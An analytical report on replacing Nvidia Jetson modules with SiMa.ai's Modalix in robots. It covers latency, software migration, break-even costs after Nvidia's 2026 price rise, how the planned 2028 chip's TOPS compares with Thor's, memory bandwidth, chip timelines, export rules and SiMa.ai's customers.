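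Calculated speeds also tend to be too high. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* calculates that π0 takes 53 milliseconds per run on Thor, while *VLA-HWBench* reports 405 milliseconds for π0.5. Different model versions and software explain part of that gap. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026), a controller took 225 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, about twice the calculated minimum of 108. The same controller's calculated minimum on Thor was higher, at 340 milliseconds, because Thor's memory is slower.

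By the estimates, Modalix could produce movements fast enough for three of the four models in the table. The robot would still react slowly, because a new image can't affect its movements until the next run is complete. With π0.5, that would take at least 1.08 seconds on Modalix. A person walking at 1.4 meters a second would cover 1.5 meters in that time, compared with 57 centimeters on Thor. With either chip, a robot that works near people would need a separate, faster object detector to trigger an emergency stop. On Modalix, the detector would also have to share the memory with the control model, so a buyer should measure how long the stop takes while both are running.

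## Moving a product's software from Nvidia to SiMa.ai

A robot maker that replaces a Jetson module with a Modalix has to move both its AI models and the application around them, and the models are usually easier to move. A trained model consists of mathematical operations and weights, and neither depends on a particular chip. The application reads the cameras, prepares the images, tracks objects between frames and decides what the machine should do, and much of its code may call Nvidia's libraries.

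### What ties a product to Nvidia

In *Breaking Free from the CUDA Lock-in*, a post on SiMa.ai's website, Roldan and Davila (2025) argue that most teams have never written any CUDA. These teams use frameworks such as PyTorch, which call CUDA in the background to speed up training but leave none of it in the finished model. That is a fair description of most models. But some robot makers have written their own CUDA code, for example to turn laser scans into a map, and that code runs only on Nvidia's chips. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a thread on a forum for robot developers, one contributor wrote that anyone who needs CUDA and lacks the resources to rewrite the code has no real alternative to Nvidia.

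Jetson developers also usually use Nvidia's TensorRT software to compile a model from its portable form into a "plan" file for a particular GPU. Roldan and Davila complain that these files work only with specific software versions. That is becoming less true. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating TensorRT from 10.x to 11.x on Jetson/JetPack*, version 11 can run files built with version 10, but not with earlier versions. Plan files still don't run on other makers' chips, so a company that received only the plan file from a supplier has to ask for the original model.

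NVIDIA's *Developer Resources for Robotics and Edge AI Applications* lists other tools that a product may depend on, including DeepStream for video and Fleet Command for updating devices in the field. Nvidia's robot simulator is less of a problem because it runs on a workstation, not in the robot, so a company can keep training in it and export the results.

Developers also prefer tools they already know. SiliconANGLE's *SiMa.ai cuts physical AI deployment from months to days* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of edge AI at almost 39 percent, with Qualcomm second at roughly 20. It also says that most developers learn on Nvidia's platform because most cloud hardware uses CUDA. Engineers who know SiMa.ai's tools are presumably rare, so a customer will have to train its own.

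Some Jetson customers have to redo their software even if they stay with Nvidia, which makes them SiMa.ai's best prospects. In April 2026, CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reported that Nvidia was phasing out four older module families because their type of memory had become scarce. The oldest, the TX2 modules, share no software version with Orin, according to Connect Tech's *Jetson TX2i, TX2 NX, Nano, Xavier Migration Guide* (2026). Moving from a TX2 to an Orin therefore requires new versions of the operating system, CUDA and TensorRT. But many of these customers have probably made their choice already, since Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA is phasing out older Jetson modules as LPDDR4 supply gets tighter* gave 1 July 2026 as the deadline for final orders.

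### Fitting the module

Rangasayee (2026) promises in *Dismantling the GPU Moat to Scale Physical AI* that customers won't have to redesign their carrier boards to fit the Modalix module. This has some independent support, since ARK, which makes drone electronics, sells the module on the same carrier board it sells for Jetsons. But ARK warns customers not to follow the Jetson instructions for installing the system software or connecting a console.

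A buyer should check the module's revision first. *Modalix DevKit*, a page in SiMa.ai's older documentation, says revision 1 works only on the company's own development board. Revision 2, which carries a sticker, works on other makers' boards. The development kit on general sale at the time contained revision 1, so its owner could not have tried the module in an existing product.

A pin-compatible module may not support all the functions of the one it replaces. Even for a swap between two compatible Nvidia modules, RidgeRun, an embedded-software company, advises checking the power supply, the cooling, the function assigned to each pin and the board's low-level software. Some failures are obvious, such as a board that won't start or a camera that Linux can't find. A CAN connector on the carrier board might stop working, since the Modalix module doesn't appear to support CAN. Overheating takes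 longer to notice. The development kit draws 8 to 12 watts depending on the workload, so a product in a sealed case designed for "under 10 watts" could run well for half an hour and then start dropping frames.

### Moving the models

The team next exports each model to ONNX, a file format that most AI frameworks and chip makers support. A model can export successfully and still fail to compile, because ONNX defines many more operations than SiMa.ai's compiler supports. Roldan and Davila are therefore too optimistic when they say a successful export immediately proves that a model is portable.

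Developers call the repair "graph surgery". Some edits don't change the result. For example, according to *Model compatibility*, the compiler can raise numbers only to the powers 0.5, −0.5, 2 and 3, so a developer can replace x⁴ with squaring x twice. Other edits are approximations. The compiler can't enlarge an image by cubic interpolation, which draws smooth curves between pixels, so a developer has to use linear interpolation, which draws straight lines. The model then processes slightly different numbers from those it was trained on and may need some retraining.

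Reducing the model to 8-bit numbers is riskier because a failure produces no error message. The weights are known in advance, but the values that pass between layers depend on the image, so the software runs sample images to find their range. Suppose the values in one layer stay between −4 and 4 in ordinary scenes but reach 40 when the sun shines into the lens. If the samples include no such scene, the chip will cut the values off at 4. If they include one and the software covers the whole range, the gaps between the 8-bit values become ten times as wide and ordinary scenes lose detail. The default method in *Quantization* looks for a compromise that keeps the average squared error small.

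The only signs of a badly chosen range are missed people or false alarms. It can be fixed with more varied samples, a different method or the 16-bit BF16 format for the affected layers. A contributor to the forum thread preferred Jetson for vision software that needs FP16, another 16-bit format. BF16 keeps fewer digits than FP16, so a model that works in FP16 needs to be retested in BF16.

The team can then compile the model. According to *Graph surgery*, the compiler produces one program file if the whole model fits on the accelerator and may produce several if some operations have to run elsewhere on the chip, so a developer can spot a split model by counting the files. A split model still gives the right answers, but more slowly. Developers usually fix this by editing the operations that didn't fit.

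### Rebuilding the application

DeepStream and SiMa.ai's software both build on GStreamer, an open-source framework in which developers connect blocks that each do one job, such as decoding video. Developers can therefore keep the overall design of a Jetson application, but not the blocks that Nvidia wrote for its GPUs. Ordinary C++ and Python code is more likely to carry over because both modules run Linux on Arm cores.

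Subtle mistakes are easy to make when preparing the images. If the old code padded a wide picture with gray bars to make it square and the new code stretches it, people look taller and thinner than in the training pictures. Swapping red and blue also makes the images differ from the training pictures. In both cases, the application still runs at full speed but detects fewer objects.

For image processing that a team wrote in CUDA, Roldan and Davila suggest ordinary code on the Arm cores. That is fine for small jobs, but with full-HD video it may give the cores work that the vision unit does in SiMa.ai's camera tutorial. A team can recognize this mistake when the processor is at full load while the accelerator is idle for lack of images.

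Object tracking needs to be tested separately from detection. If the new tracker gives a person a new number after they pass behind a pillar, a people counter will count them twice, even though the detector made no mistake.

### Testing and certifying the product again

AMD's *Model Accuracy Validation Methodology* describes tests that would suit Modalix as well as AMD's own chips. The team measures the accuracy of the original model on a PC, then the reduced-precision version on a PC, and finally the compiled version on the chip. The compiled version's result must be within 1 percent of the reduced-precision version's. If the original finds 90 percent of people, the 8-bit version on the PC finds 89.5 percent and the chip finds 86 percent, rounding accounts for only half a point of the loss, so the main fault must lie in the compiled program, its settings or the preparation of the images.

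Engineers have to measure the delay from the camera to the command, and the slowest frames matter more than the average. A camera running at 30 frames a second captures 108,000 frames an hour, so even if 99.9 percent meet the deadline, 108 an hour are late.

Finally, the maker has to find out which certificates the new module affects. A different computer changes the product's heat and radio interference. If the product is a machine that works near people, it also changes part of the evidence that the machine will stop in time. The maker may discover a failure only in a test laboratory, after the software is finished. Nvidia has an advantage for machines that work near people. Connect Tech plans to support a version of Nvidia's coming T3000 module with functional safety certification, whereas the brief for SiMa.ai's module, *Modalix System on Module (SoM)*, lists secure startup but no safety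 certificate.

### What Palette Neat does

SiMa.ai launched Palette Neat on 16 June 2026 to automate much of this work. It combines a programming library with instructions for AI coding agents. *Palette Product Brief v1.2* (2026) lists three steps for using the library: load a compiled model; connect it to inputs, outputs and other models; and run the result. *Palette Neat Official Release* (2026) lists ready-made patterns for common jobs such as object detection, tracking and depth estimation.

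The development software includes "skills", or prepared instructions, for other companies' coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, according to *Neat eLxr SDK*. A developer might ask for a program that counts people coming through a door. The agent writes the code, builds it and runs it on a development kit on the same network, then uses any errors to correct the code and try again. Another skill guides the agent through graph surgery, which involves inspecting a model, editing the unsupported parts and checking the result.

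Rangasayee's example is much more ambitious. A developer asks the agent to combine 16 cameras, two laser scanners and a radar, and specifies the speed, delay and power. An agent can write that program, but it can't change the hardware. The module's video decoder handles 4K video at 60 frames a second, equivalent to eight full-HD cameras at 30. If all 16 cameras sent compressed full-HD video, the decoder could manage only 15 frames a second from each. A good agent would have to reply that a faster rate is impossible, or propose smaller pictures.

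Palette 3.0 makes larger applications easier to move. Popa reported that it can send several models straight to the accelerator at once, which suits a robot that has to watch for people while it answers a question. It also runs separate Docker containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Many Jetson developers already ship their software in containers, and those that don't use Nvidia's libraries may need few changes. Palette 3.0 also supports mixture-of-experts models, so a company already using one doesn't have to switch to another type.

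### Months to days, and CUDA in one day

SiMa.ai said that development would take days or hours instead of months and that customers could keep about 90 percent of their existing code (*SiMa.ai Launches Palette Neat, Industry's First Agentic Environment for Physical AI*, 2026). The announcement cites no test, application or customer to support either claim.

A migration that keeps 90 percent of the code can still take months. If an application has 50,000 lines and one engineer produces 50 finished, tested lines a day, replacing the 5,000 lines that change would take 100 working days, or about five months. An agent could probably write those lines in a few hours, but SiMa.ai hasn't published how long its customers then spend checking them on a real machine.

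Roldan and Davila also cite no sample for their claim that about 95 percent of models move "with zero friction." If the claim is right, a robot with five unrelated models still has a 23 percent chance that at least one will need extra work (1 − 0.95⁵).

The claim about CUDA is bolder and has even less evidence. Koetsier wrote that a company can move its CUDA codebase to SiMa.ai in a day, but didn't say whose code, how much of it or who timed the work. Hart mentions libraries for porting CUDA and TensorRT code. Yet SiMa.ai's migration guide, *Reduce Your Reliance on NVIDIA Jetson*, comes with a 14-point checklist that covers everything from assessment to production. A day is believable for a standard detector with one camera, and perhaps for getting a first version of something larger to start, but not for a product that has to pass heat and safety tests.

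No SiMa.ai customer seems to have published an account of moving a product from Jetson. The developers in the forum thread discussed chips from AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Rockchip, but not SiMa.ai. One had moved lighter work to Intel-based computers but warned that Rockchip's immature tools cause trouble later. The same worry applies to Palette Neat, which SiMa.ai launched as versions 0.1.0 and 0.2.0, numbers that developers usually give to software that may still change a lot. Only eight months earlier, Roldan and Davila were recommending Edgematic, an older SiMa.ai tool for building applications.

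A buyer can test the claims with a development kit, which cost $1,499 in August 2025, and a week or two of an engineer's time. The best test is to port the part of the product with the most CUDA code, because a standard detector will almost certainly work and so would tell the buyer little.

### Nvidia's case for staying

Nvidia offers its own customers much the same help. It advertises DeepStream skills for coding agents such as Claude Code and says they cut the time needed to code a video application from 8 weeks to 8 hours, a factor of 40 assuming a 40-hour week. Nvidia gives no more evidence for this than SiMa.ai gives for its figures. If both companies are right, agents reduce the work of developing for Nvidia as well as the work of leaving it, and the choice depends on power consumption, price and supply.

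Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, argued in June 2026 that Jetson's programmability and agent skills help developers bring products to market sooner and lower the total cost of ownership. Programmability is the stronger point, because CUDA users can add missing operations themselves. The cost argument weakened a month later, when Nvidia raised its prices.

Nvidia also promises long-term supply. *Product Lifecycle Extension of Jetson Xavier NX and Jetson Orin family* extended sales of Orin modules to early 2032. The same notice extended sales of the 16 GB Xavier NX to early 2028, but Nvidia's partners now expect the last Xavier NX shipments in July 2027. Orin may fare better because it uses a newer type of memory, but the 2032 date is evidently not guaranteed.

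### When the switch pays for itself

The number of units a company has to sell to recover its costs is

units = one-off cost of switching ÷ saving per unit

Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* gives Nvidia's old and new prices for July 2026. The Modalix prices come from *SiMa.ai Next-Gen Platform for Physical AI in Production*, the company's August 2025 announcement. All the prices are for orders of at least 1,000 modules.

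| Jetson module | Old price | July 2026 price | Modalix module, 2025 price | Saving at old price | Saving at July 2026 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano, 8 GB | $299 | $399 | 8 GB, $349 | −$50 | $50 |
| Orin NX, 8 GB | $399 | $649 | 8 GB, $349 | $50 | $300 |
| Orin NX, 16 GB | $599 | $999 | 32 GB, $599 | $0 | $400 |

Nvidia's price rise created most of the saving, but part of that saving may not be real, because SiMa.ai has to buy memory too. Connect Tech reported that memory prices rose by 50 to 55 percent in a single quarter of 2026. If SiMa.ai's 8 GB module went up by 63 percent, as the 8 GB Orin NX did, it would now cost $568, only $81 less than the NX. If it went up by a third, as the 8 GB Orin Nano did, it would cost $67 more than the Nano, and a lower module price could never cover the cost of switching.

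Suppose the migration takes two engineers six months, at $200,000 a year each, and new tests and certificates cost $50,000. The total is $250,000. If Palette Neat cuts the engineering to two weeks, the total falls to about $65,000. (All of these costs are assumptions, as is the idea that one Modalix can do the Jetson's job.)

| Saving per unit | Units to break even, six months of work | Units to break even, two weeks of work |
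|---|---|---|
| $300 (8 GB Orin NX, Modalix at its 2025 price) | 830 | 220 |
| $81 (8 GB Orin NX, Modalix up 63 percent) | 3,100 | 800 |
| $50 (8 GB Orin Nano, Modalix at its 2025 price) | 5,000 | 1,300 |

Faster programming greatly reduces the cost of migration, but no coding agent can remove testing and certification, which account for more than three quarters of the cost in the two-week case. One developer in the forum thread said a price rise is bearable for one robot but not for 200. Yet even a saving of $300 per unit would total only $60,000 across 200 robots, slightly less than the cheaper migration would cost.

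Lower power use adds to the saving. A device that runs around the clock on 10 fewer watts uses 88 fewer kilowatt-hours a year, worth $13 at 15 cents each. Over five years that comes to $66, which would more than double the $50 saving and add about a fifth to the $300 one.

A company with robots already in the field also has to maintain two versions of its software until its last Jetson is out of service. If that takes half of one engineer's time, it costs $100,000 a year. At a saving of $300 per unit, the company would have to sell about 333 units a year to cover that cost.

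## Comparing the chip planned for 2028 with Nvidia's Thor

SiMa.ai says its next chip will reach 1,000 dense TOPS, twenty times the peak of Modalix, and arrive in the first half of 2028. Dina and Evertiq report the TOPS figure but not the chip's power. Hart gives the power as 60 watts and reports a claim of twice Thor's performance at the same power. Koetsier also reports twice Thor's performance, but "at a fraction of the wattage," which is a much stronger claim.

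None of these articles gives the number of bits used in each operation, which alone can double or halve the performance the figure represents. The 60-watt figure may also be unreliable, because only Hart reports it, and Hart got another detail of the funding round wrong.

At 60 watts, the chip would use much more power than Modalix. Dina lists drones among the intended uses, along with humanoid robots, driver assistance and car cockpits, but the drones would have to be large, since a 60-watt computer shortens a small drone's flight time by nearly a quarter.

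### Putting TOPS figures on one basis

Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion operations a second for the T5000, its largest Thor module. That figure counts 4-bit operations, including skipped ones, at the module's highest power setting. Dotson puts the two companies' figures side by side without converting them, so SiMa.ai's planned chip looks half as fast.

Half of the operations in Thor's total are multiplications that the chip skips. It can skip half the multiplications in a layer only if the developer has first set half the weights to zero in a regular pattern, and the model still has to work afterward. A robot maker with an ordinary model gets the dense figure, which excludes the skipped operations.

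The 4-bit format is a bigger compromise. A single number in it can take only 15 different values, so the chip rescales the numbers in groups of 16 or 32 to cover a useful range. Models that lose too much accuracy this way need 8 bits, and Thor does half as many 8-bit operations. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2026) confirms both steps:

- 2,070 ÷ 2 = 1,035 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second
- 1,035 ÷ 2 = 517 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second

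Thor's 8-bit figure is for floating-point numbers, but the data sheet equates it with INT8 TOPS, the unit SiMa.ai has used for its own chips. Even at the same speed, the floating-point format can be more convenient for developers. Nvidia estimates that its 8-bit floating-point format covers a range about 2,000 times as wide as INT8's, so it depends less on the sample images that developers use to set the range.

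The T5000's peak also depends on its power setting. The peak is 517 in a mode where the T5000 slows down once it draws more than 130 watts, and 455 in the default 120-watt mode.

| Module | Power | Advertised, 4-bit | Dense 4-bit | Dense 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5000, highest setting | up to 130 W | 2,070 | 1,035 | 517 |
| T5000, default setting | 120 W | 1,820 | 910 | 455 |
| T4000, default setting | 70 W | 1,200 | 600 | 300 |
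| T3000, due in early 2027 | about 65 W | 865 | 432 (estimate) | 216 (estimate) |
| T2000, due in early 2027 | – | 400 | 200 (estimate) | 100 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that the advertised figures for the two smaller modules are sparse. Nvidia doesn't say so in its announcement, but the 2,000 teraflops it gives there for the top of the range is the T5000's sparse figure. The 65-watt figure comes from Nvidia's statement that the T3000 needs roughly half the T5000's power.

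Nvidia also sells a version of Thor for cars, and lists its developer kit at up to 1,000 INT8 TOPS and 350 watts. The 350 watts is for a whole development computer, so these figures don't show that SiMa.ai's chip, at 1,000 TOPS and 60 watts, is almost six times as efficient. Nvidia's 1,000 TOPS is probably a sparse figure, since the T5000 reaches 1,035 TOPS at 8 bits only when it skips operations.

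### Two ways to be twice as fast as Thor

If SiMa.ai means 8-bit operations, its chip would have 1.9 times the T5000's peak throughput (1,000 ÷ 517) while using 60 watts instead of 130. That fits Koetsier's version of the claim.

If SiMa.ai means 4-bit operations, the chip would only match the T5000. But the T4000 does 600 trillion of them per second at 70 watts, or about 514 trillion at 60 watts if its speed falls in proportion to its power. SiMa.ai's figure of 1,000 trillion is again 1.9 times as much, this time at equal power, which fits Hart's version. Both reporters may have passed on correct calculations, but for chips whose speeds differ by a factor of two.

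SiMa.ai's earlier chips suggest that it would measure the 2028 chip's performance in 8-bit operations. The first chip calculated only in INT8, and Modalix added longer formats but no shorter one. But SiMa.ai might use 4-bit operations instead, because Sorber (2026) reports in *From Concept to Tape-Out* that the company will tailor its third generation further to language models, which Modalix already stores in 4 bits. Nvidia also advertises 4-bit performance, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

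The new chip would do 4.2 times as many operations per watt as the T5000 in the 8-bit case, and about 1.9 times as many as the T4000 in the 4-bit case. Both ratios are well below the tenfold advantage that SiMa.ai already advertises for Modalix. The lead could be smaller still, because Nvidia's power figures cover the whole module, including up to 128 GB of memory. If SiMa.ai's 60 watts covers only the chip, and the memory and voltage converters add 20 watts, the 8-bit ratio falls from 4.2 to 3.1.

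The target of 1,000 TOPS at 60 watts, or 16.7 TOPS per watt, is ambitious by SiMa.ai's own record. Modalix delivers about 5 TOPS per watt, based on its official figures of 50 TOPS and 10 watts, and Prasad's post for Arm, written before the company had made a chip, set a goal of 10. The articles don't name the new chip's manufacturing process, but if a newer process halved the energy per operation, Modalix's 5 would become 10. A better design would then have to improve efficiency by another factor of 1.7. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could do that, which is another reason to ask which number format the target assumes.

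A data-center chip from another startup, Tensordyne, gives a rough outside comparison. It does 2,100 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second at 300 watts, or 7 trillion per watt, according to TweakTown's *US AI startup Tensordyne claims 3nm Napier chip outperforms NVIDIA Blackwell*. Data-center chips give up some efficiency for speed, so SiMa.ai's chip could be more efficient, but beating Tensordyne's by a factor of 2.4 would still be remarkable.

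A buyer should also ask whether one chip will deliver the 1,000 TOPS. SiliconANGLE's (2024) report on the Modalix launch listed configurations of up to 200 TOPS, and Sorber explains that SiMa.ai reaches 200 with a cluster of four chips. Twenty Modalix chips would already add up to 1,000 TOPS, at close to 200 watts, but data would have to travel between the chips, which takes time and energy.

The new chip's size is a good reason for SiMa.ai to build it from several pieces of silicon, called chiplets. Dhruvanarayan told Sorber that Modalix measures 25 square millimeters, so twenty of them would cover 500 square millimeters. The new design won't need twenty sets of Arm cores, and a newer process would shrink it, but it would still be far larger than Modalix. A large chip is more likely to contain a manufacturing flaw, and one flaw can ruin the whole chip. With chiplets, the manufacturer throws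 away only the faulty piece.

### What memory 1,000 TOPS would need

Peak TOPS measures how fast a chip can compute when its data always arrives on time. When data arrives late, the peak can matter little. Nvidia's T3000 module has 42 percent of the T5000's peak but the same memory bandwidth, 273 GB a second, and Nvidia says the two perform similarly on language models, vision-language models and models that control robots. Doubling the peak alone should therefore hardly speed up these models.

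The new chip's memory may therefore matter more to customers than its TOPS, yet the September coverage gives no bandwidth for it. The amount it needs depends on the job:

bandwidth needed = operations per second ÷ operations per byte read

In a language model with 4-bit weights, each byte holds two weights, and each weight takes two operations per token. The chip therefore performs 4 operations per byte for every token it processes each time it reads the weights.

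| Job | Tokens per reading | Operations per byte | Bandwidth that keeps 1,000 TOPS busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing text for one user | 1 | 4 | 250,000 GB/s |
| Checking 16 drafted tokens | 16 | 64 | 15,600 GB/s |
| Reading a 256-token prompt | 256 | 1,024 | 980 GB/s |
| Reading a 1,024-token prompt | 1,024 | 4,096 | 244 GB/s |

If its memory were as fast as Thor's, the new chip could use its full peak computing speed only on long prompts. That would still help in the car-assistant example, where reading the 1,024-token prompt caused most of the wait. If the new chip used the same share of its peak as Modalix, that step would take 0.11 seconds instead of 2.15.

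Generating text twice as fast as Thor would take twice Thor's memory bandwidth, or 546 GB a second, unless SiMa.ai used its bandwidth much more fully than Nvidia does. Thor gets its bandwidth from 256 data lines. With the same kind of memory, SiMa.ai would need 512, four times as many as Modalix has, and the extra lines would take up space on the chip and the board.

Moving data to and from memory also uses power. The lowest figure Lee and Bruck give for off-chip memory is 250 picojoules per 64 bits. At that rate, moving 546 GB a second takes 17 watts. Matching Modalix's bandwidth per TOPS would take 2,048 GB a second and 64 watts, more than the new chip's entire reported power budget. SiMa.ai will almost certainly have to accept less bandwidth per TOPS or buy the stacked memory that data-center chips use, which needs less energy per byte but costs far more.

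Vision models can hit the same limit. The example layer from the camera pipeline has 944 million multiplications, which would take 1.9 microseconds at 1,000 TOPS. Moving its 3.3 MB of inputs and outputs to and from memory would take 12 microseconds at Thor's memory bandwidth, so the accelerator would be idle most of the time. On Modalix the two times are nearly equal, with 38 microseconds for the arithmetic and 32 for moving the data.

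Keeping the images on the chip avoids the wait. SiliconANGLE reported that Modalix has 25 MB of on-chip memory, which is plenty for this layer with one camera. With eight cameras, the layer's data would take 26 MB. A 1,000-TOPS chip for cars would need much more on-chip memory than that, and that memory would take up a large part of the silicon.

SiMa.ai's Dhruvanarayan has acknowledged the problem, telling Sorber that for models with 7 or 10 billion parameters "you never have enough DRAM bandwidth" (DRAM is the main memory). Micron's investment also came with closer joint work on combining compute and memory, according to *SiMa.ai Secures Strategic Investment from Micron*.

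### From design to production

Chip engineers first write a description, called RTL, of what the circuits should do and test it on an emulator, a machine that imitates the chip before it exists. Then they turn the description into a physical layout and send it to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The first chips take months to make. The engineers check them for faults, customers get samples, and production starts once the chip passes its reliability tests.

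SiMa.ai took 18 months to get Modalix from RTL to tape-out, according to Sorber. It did the whole job itself, although it had used an outside design partner for its first chip. Both chips worked in their first version, which is a real achievement, because a serious fault means changing the layout and waiting months for new chips. (Sorber was writing for Synopsys, which sold SiMa.ai the design tools, but a company can't easily ship a chip that doesn't work.)

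Even so, Modalix was two quarters late if measured by when production began. SiMa.ai began sending samples in January 2025, which arguably kept the promise it had made in *SiMa.ai Secures Funds and Readies New Generative Edge AI Platform*. "First half of 2028" could likewise refer to either samples or production.

The table applies Modalix's intervals to the new chip. It assumes four months from tape-out to samples.

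| Stage | Modalix | New chip, if production starts in June 2028 | New chip, if samples go out in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL begins | about March 2023 (estimate) | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Tape-out | about September 2024 (estimate) | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| Samples | January 2025 | November 2027 | June 2028 |
| Production | August 2025 | June 2028 | January 2029 |
| Module on general sale | early 2026 | around the end of 2028 | mid-2029 |

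Production by June 2028 is possible only if nothing is delayed. Sorber mentioned work on a third-generation chip in January 2026, about when RTL work would have had to begin. A larger chip on a newer process may also need more than 18 months, and a car version would have to pass further safety tests. Samples by June 2028 look much more likely than production. A robot maker planning a product around the chip could then expect modules in 2029.

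Tape-out is the best milestone to watch. If SiMa.ai hasn't announced it by the end of 2027, production in the first half of 2028 is practically impossible. The company should also know by then whether 60 watts is realistic, since Dhruvanarayan said the emulator's speed and power figures for Modalix came within 10 percent of those measured on the finished chip.

### What $150 million covers

Estimates for designing a large chip on the newest processes often run to several hundred million dollars, but SiMa.ai's own spending is a better guide because the company has kept its costs low. Between October 2022 and August 2025, the month Modalix reached production, its total funding rose by $168 million, to the $355 million reported in *SiMa.ai Raises $85M to Scale Physical AI, Bringing Total Funding to $355M*. That money helped pay for most of the work on Modalix and for everything else the company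 did in that period, including selling its first chip. Modalix must therefore have cost well under $168 million, unless SiMa.ai started the period with a lot of cash.

Spread evenly until mid-2028, the new round provides about $7.1 million a month, 45 percent more than the $4.9 million in the Modalix period. That increase has to pay for the chiplets, the expansion of Palette Neat and a chip with twenty times Modalix's peak performance. The round is probably enough to reach tape-out and samples. Large production orders may well need new money or a sharp rise in sales, because a chip company usually pays for them before its customers pay it.

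Licensing could help because a company that licenses its accelerator design to another chip maker collects a fee without paying for manufacturing, even before its own chip is ready. SiMa.ai is also developing a chiplet for cars with Synopsys. Dhruvanarayan said a complete automotive chip might follow if customers want one, so the company hasn't committed to that cost yet.

### Nvidia's head start

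The T3000 is due in 2027, but Nvidia's software lets a current Thor developer kit emulate it, so a company designing a robot for 2028 can test its program at the T3000's speed now. SiMa.ai's customers can write software on Modalix in the meantime, but they can't use it to measure how fast a large model will run on the planned chip, because Modalix has only a twentieth of that chip's peak performance.

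The T3000 also comes closest to the new chip's reported power. It should reach a peak of 216 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second at about 65 watts. At the same precision, SiMa.ai's chip would have 4.6 times the T3000's peak if its 1,000 TOPS are 8-bit, and 2.3 times if they are 4-bit. The T3000 would still be faster on text if SiMa.ai chose memory slower than the T3000's 273 GB a second.

By 2029, the rival may be Thor's successor. Nvidia released the AGX Orin in 2022 and Thor in August 2025, and another gap of that length would put the next chip at around the beginning of 2029. Nvidia also misses dates. Gwennap reported in *Nvidia's Thor Hammers Atlan* that Thor, which replaced an earlier design called Atlan, was due in production in early 2025. The robot modules didn't go on sale until that August, and Nvidia was aiming for general access to the car developer kit only in the fourth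 quarter.

### Export limits

The number format could also decide where SiMa.ai is allowed to sell the chip. US export rules rate chips by "total processing performance," which is dense TOPS multiplied by the number of bits. The T5000 scores about 4,140 (517 × 8). SiMa.ai's chip would score 8,000 if its 1,000 TOPS are 8-bit and 4,000 if they are 4-bit.

Under the rules the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023, a chip that wasn't meant for data centers could face controls on sales to China if it scored 4,800 or more. The 8-bit chip would be over that threshold, while Thor would be under it. SiMa.ai could make a smaller version for export, since a chip with 500 TOPS at 8 bits scores 4,000. The US government has changed its chip rules several times since 2023, so a foreign customer should check the current rules before designing a product around the full-size chip.

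## Weighing the price against customers, sales and rival companies

SiMa.ai's next chip can't bring in production sales before 2028, and the company doesn't disclose what it earns from its current ones. It has given only a growth claim, which reporters worded differently. Dina wrote that "revenue growth quadrupled" between 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, Koetsier wrote that revenue was "projected to quadruple" over the same period, even though 2025 had already ended by then.

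The two versions can be far apart. Suppose SiMa.ai had revenue of $5 million in 2024 (an invented figure).

| What quadrupled | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million |
| The growth rate, from 10% to 40% | $7 million |
| The growth rate, from 25% to 100% | $10 million |
| The growth rate, from 100% to 400% | $25 million |

"Revenue quadrupled" and "revenue growth quadrupled" are equivalent only if revenue grew by 75 percent in 2024. Four times that rate is 300 percent growth, which makes revenue four times as large. If revenue grew more slowly in 2024, quadrupling the growth rate would make revenue less than four times as large.

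Even if revenue did quadruple, the valuation is hard to judge without the starting figure. It would be about 360 times 2025 revenue if revenue grew from $1 million to $4 million, but about 36 times if it grew from $10 million to $40 million.

Modalix entered production only in August 2025, so it can't have contributed much to that year's revenue in either case. Most of the revenue must have come from the first chip, development kits and perhaps engineering fees, so revenue growth in 2025 is poor evidence of demand for Modalix, the product that competes with Jetson. The 2026 figures would be much better evidence.

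### Who pays whom

Dina names Bosch, Emerson, Micron, Synopsys and TRUMPF as "customers and partners," a phrase that covers companies SiMa.ai pays as well as those that pay it. Koetsier lists Bosch, Emerson and Micron as customers.

| Company | Main business | Known relationship | Does it buy the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Car parts, industrial equipment | Customer, according to Koetsier | Probably, amount unknown |
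| Emerson | Factory automation | Customer, according to Koetsier | Probably, amount unknown |
| Micron | Memory chips | Investor and supplier; customer, according to Koetsier | Unclear |
| TRUMPF | Industrial lasers, machine tools | Customer or partner | Plausible, amount unknown |
| Synopsys | Chip-design software | Supplier and development partner | No sign of it |

Bosch also has a personal link to SiMa.ai through Harald Kroeger, who had worked at Bosch before he became SiMa.ai's president of automotive, according to *First Generation SiMa.ai Edge AI Platform Enters Mass Production* (2023). Such a contact can make it easier to approach Bosch, but it doesn't show that Bosch has put a SiMa.ai chip into a product.

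The company's home page, *Scaling Physical AI*, shows 19 logos under the heading "Trusted by industry leaders." Four of them belong to SiMa.ai's suppliers, Arm, Micron, Synopsys and TSMC, and two belong to resellers of its products, Macnica and Think Robotics. The most likely end customers are TRUMPF and Stiga, which makes lawn mowers, including robotic ones. Bosch and Emerson are missing, though large companies often don't let suppliers use their logos.

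None of these companies seems to have said how many SiMa.ai chips it buys or which of its products contain them. An investor could have seen the contracts before the round, but outsiders can't tell from the list how large each relationship is.

### Drones and defense

Drones are probably SiMa.ai's best chance of early sales. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, expects them to be the first physical AI machines that companies use on a large scale, in logistics, surveillance and business. A drone maker can also change its electronics faster than a carmaker can.

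The company made two drone announcements in the months before the round. In June it announced a partnership with Mistral Solutions, an Indian firm that designs embedded electronics and drones and is unrelated to the French AI company Mistral (*SiMa.ai and Mistral Solutions, a subsidiary of AXISCADES, Partner*, 2026). In August, three days before a seminar in Taipei, it said it would show "production-ready" drone hardware there with AVerMedia, a Taiwanese electronics maker (*SiMa.ai and AVerMedia to Showcase Integrated Drone AI Solution*, 2026).

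Both partners mainly help SiMa.ai reach customers. Mistral Solutions designs drones and AVerMedia builds hardware, so SiMa.ai's sales depend on the drone makers these partners supply. A partnership and a trade-show demonstration also come well before a production order.

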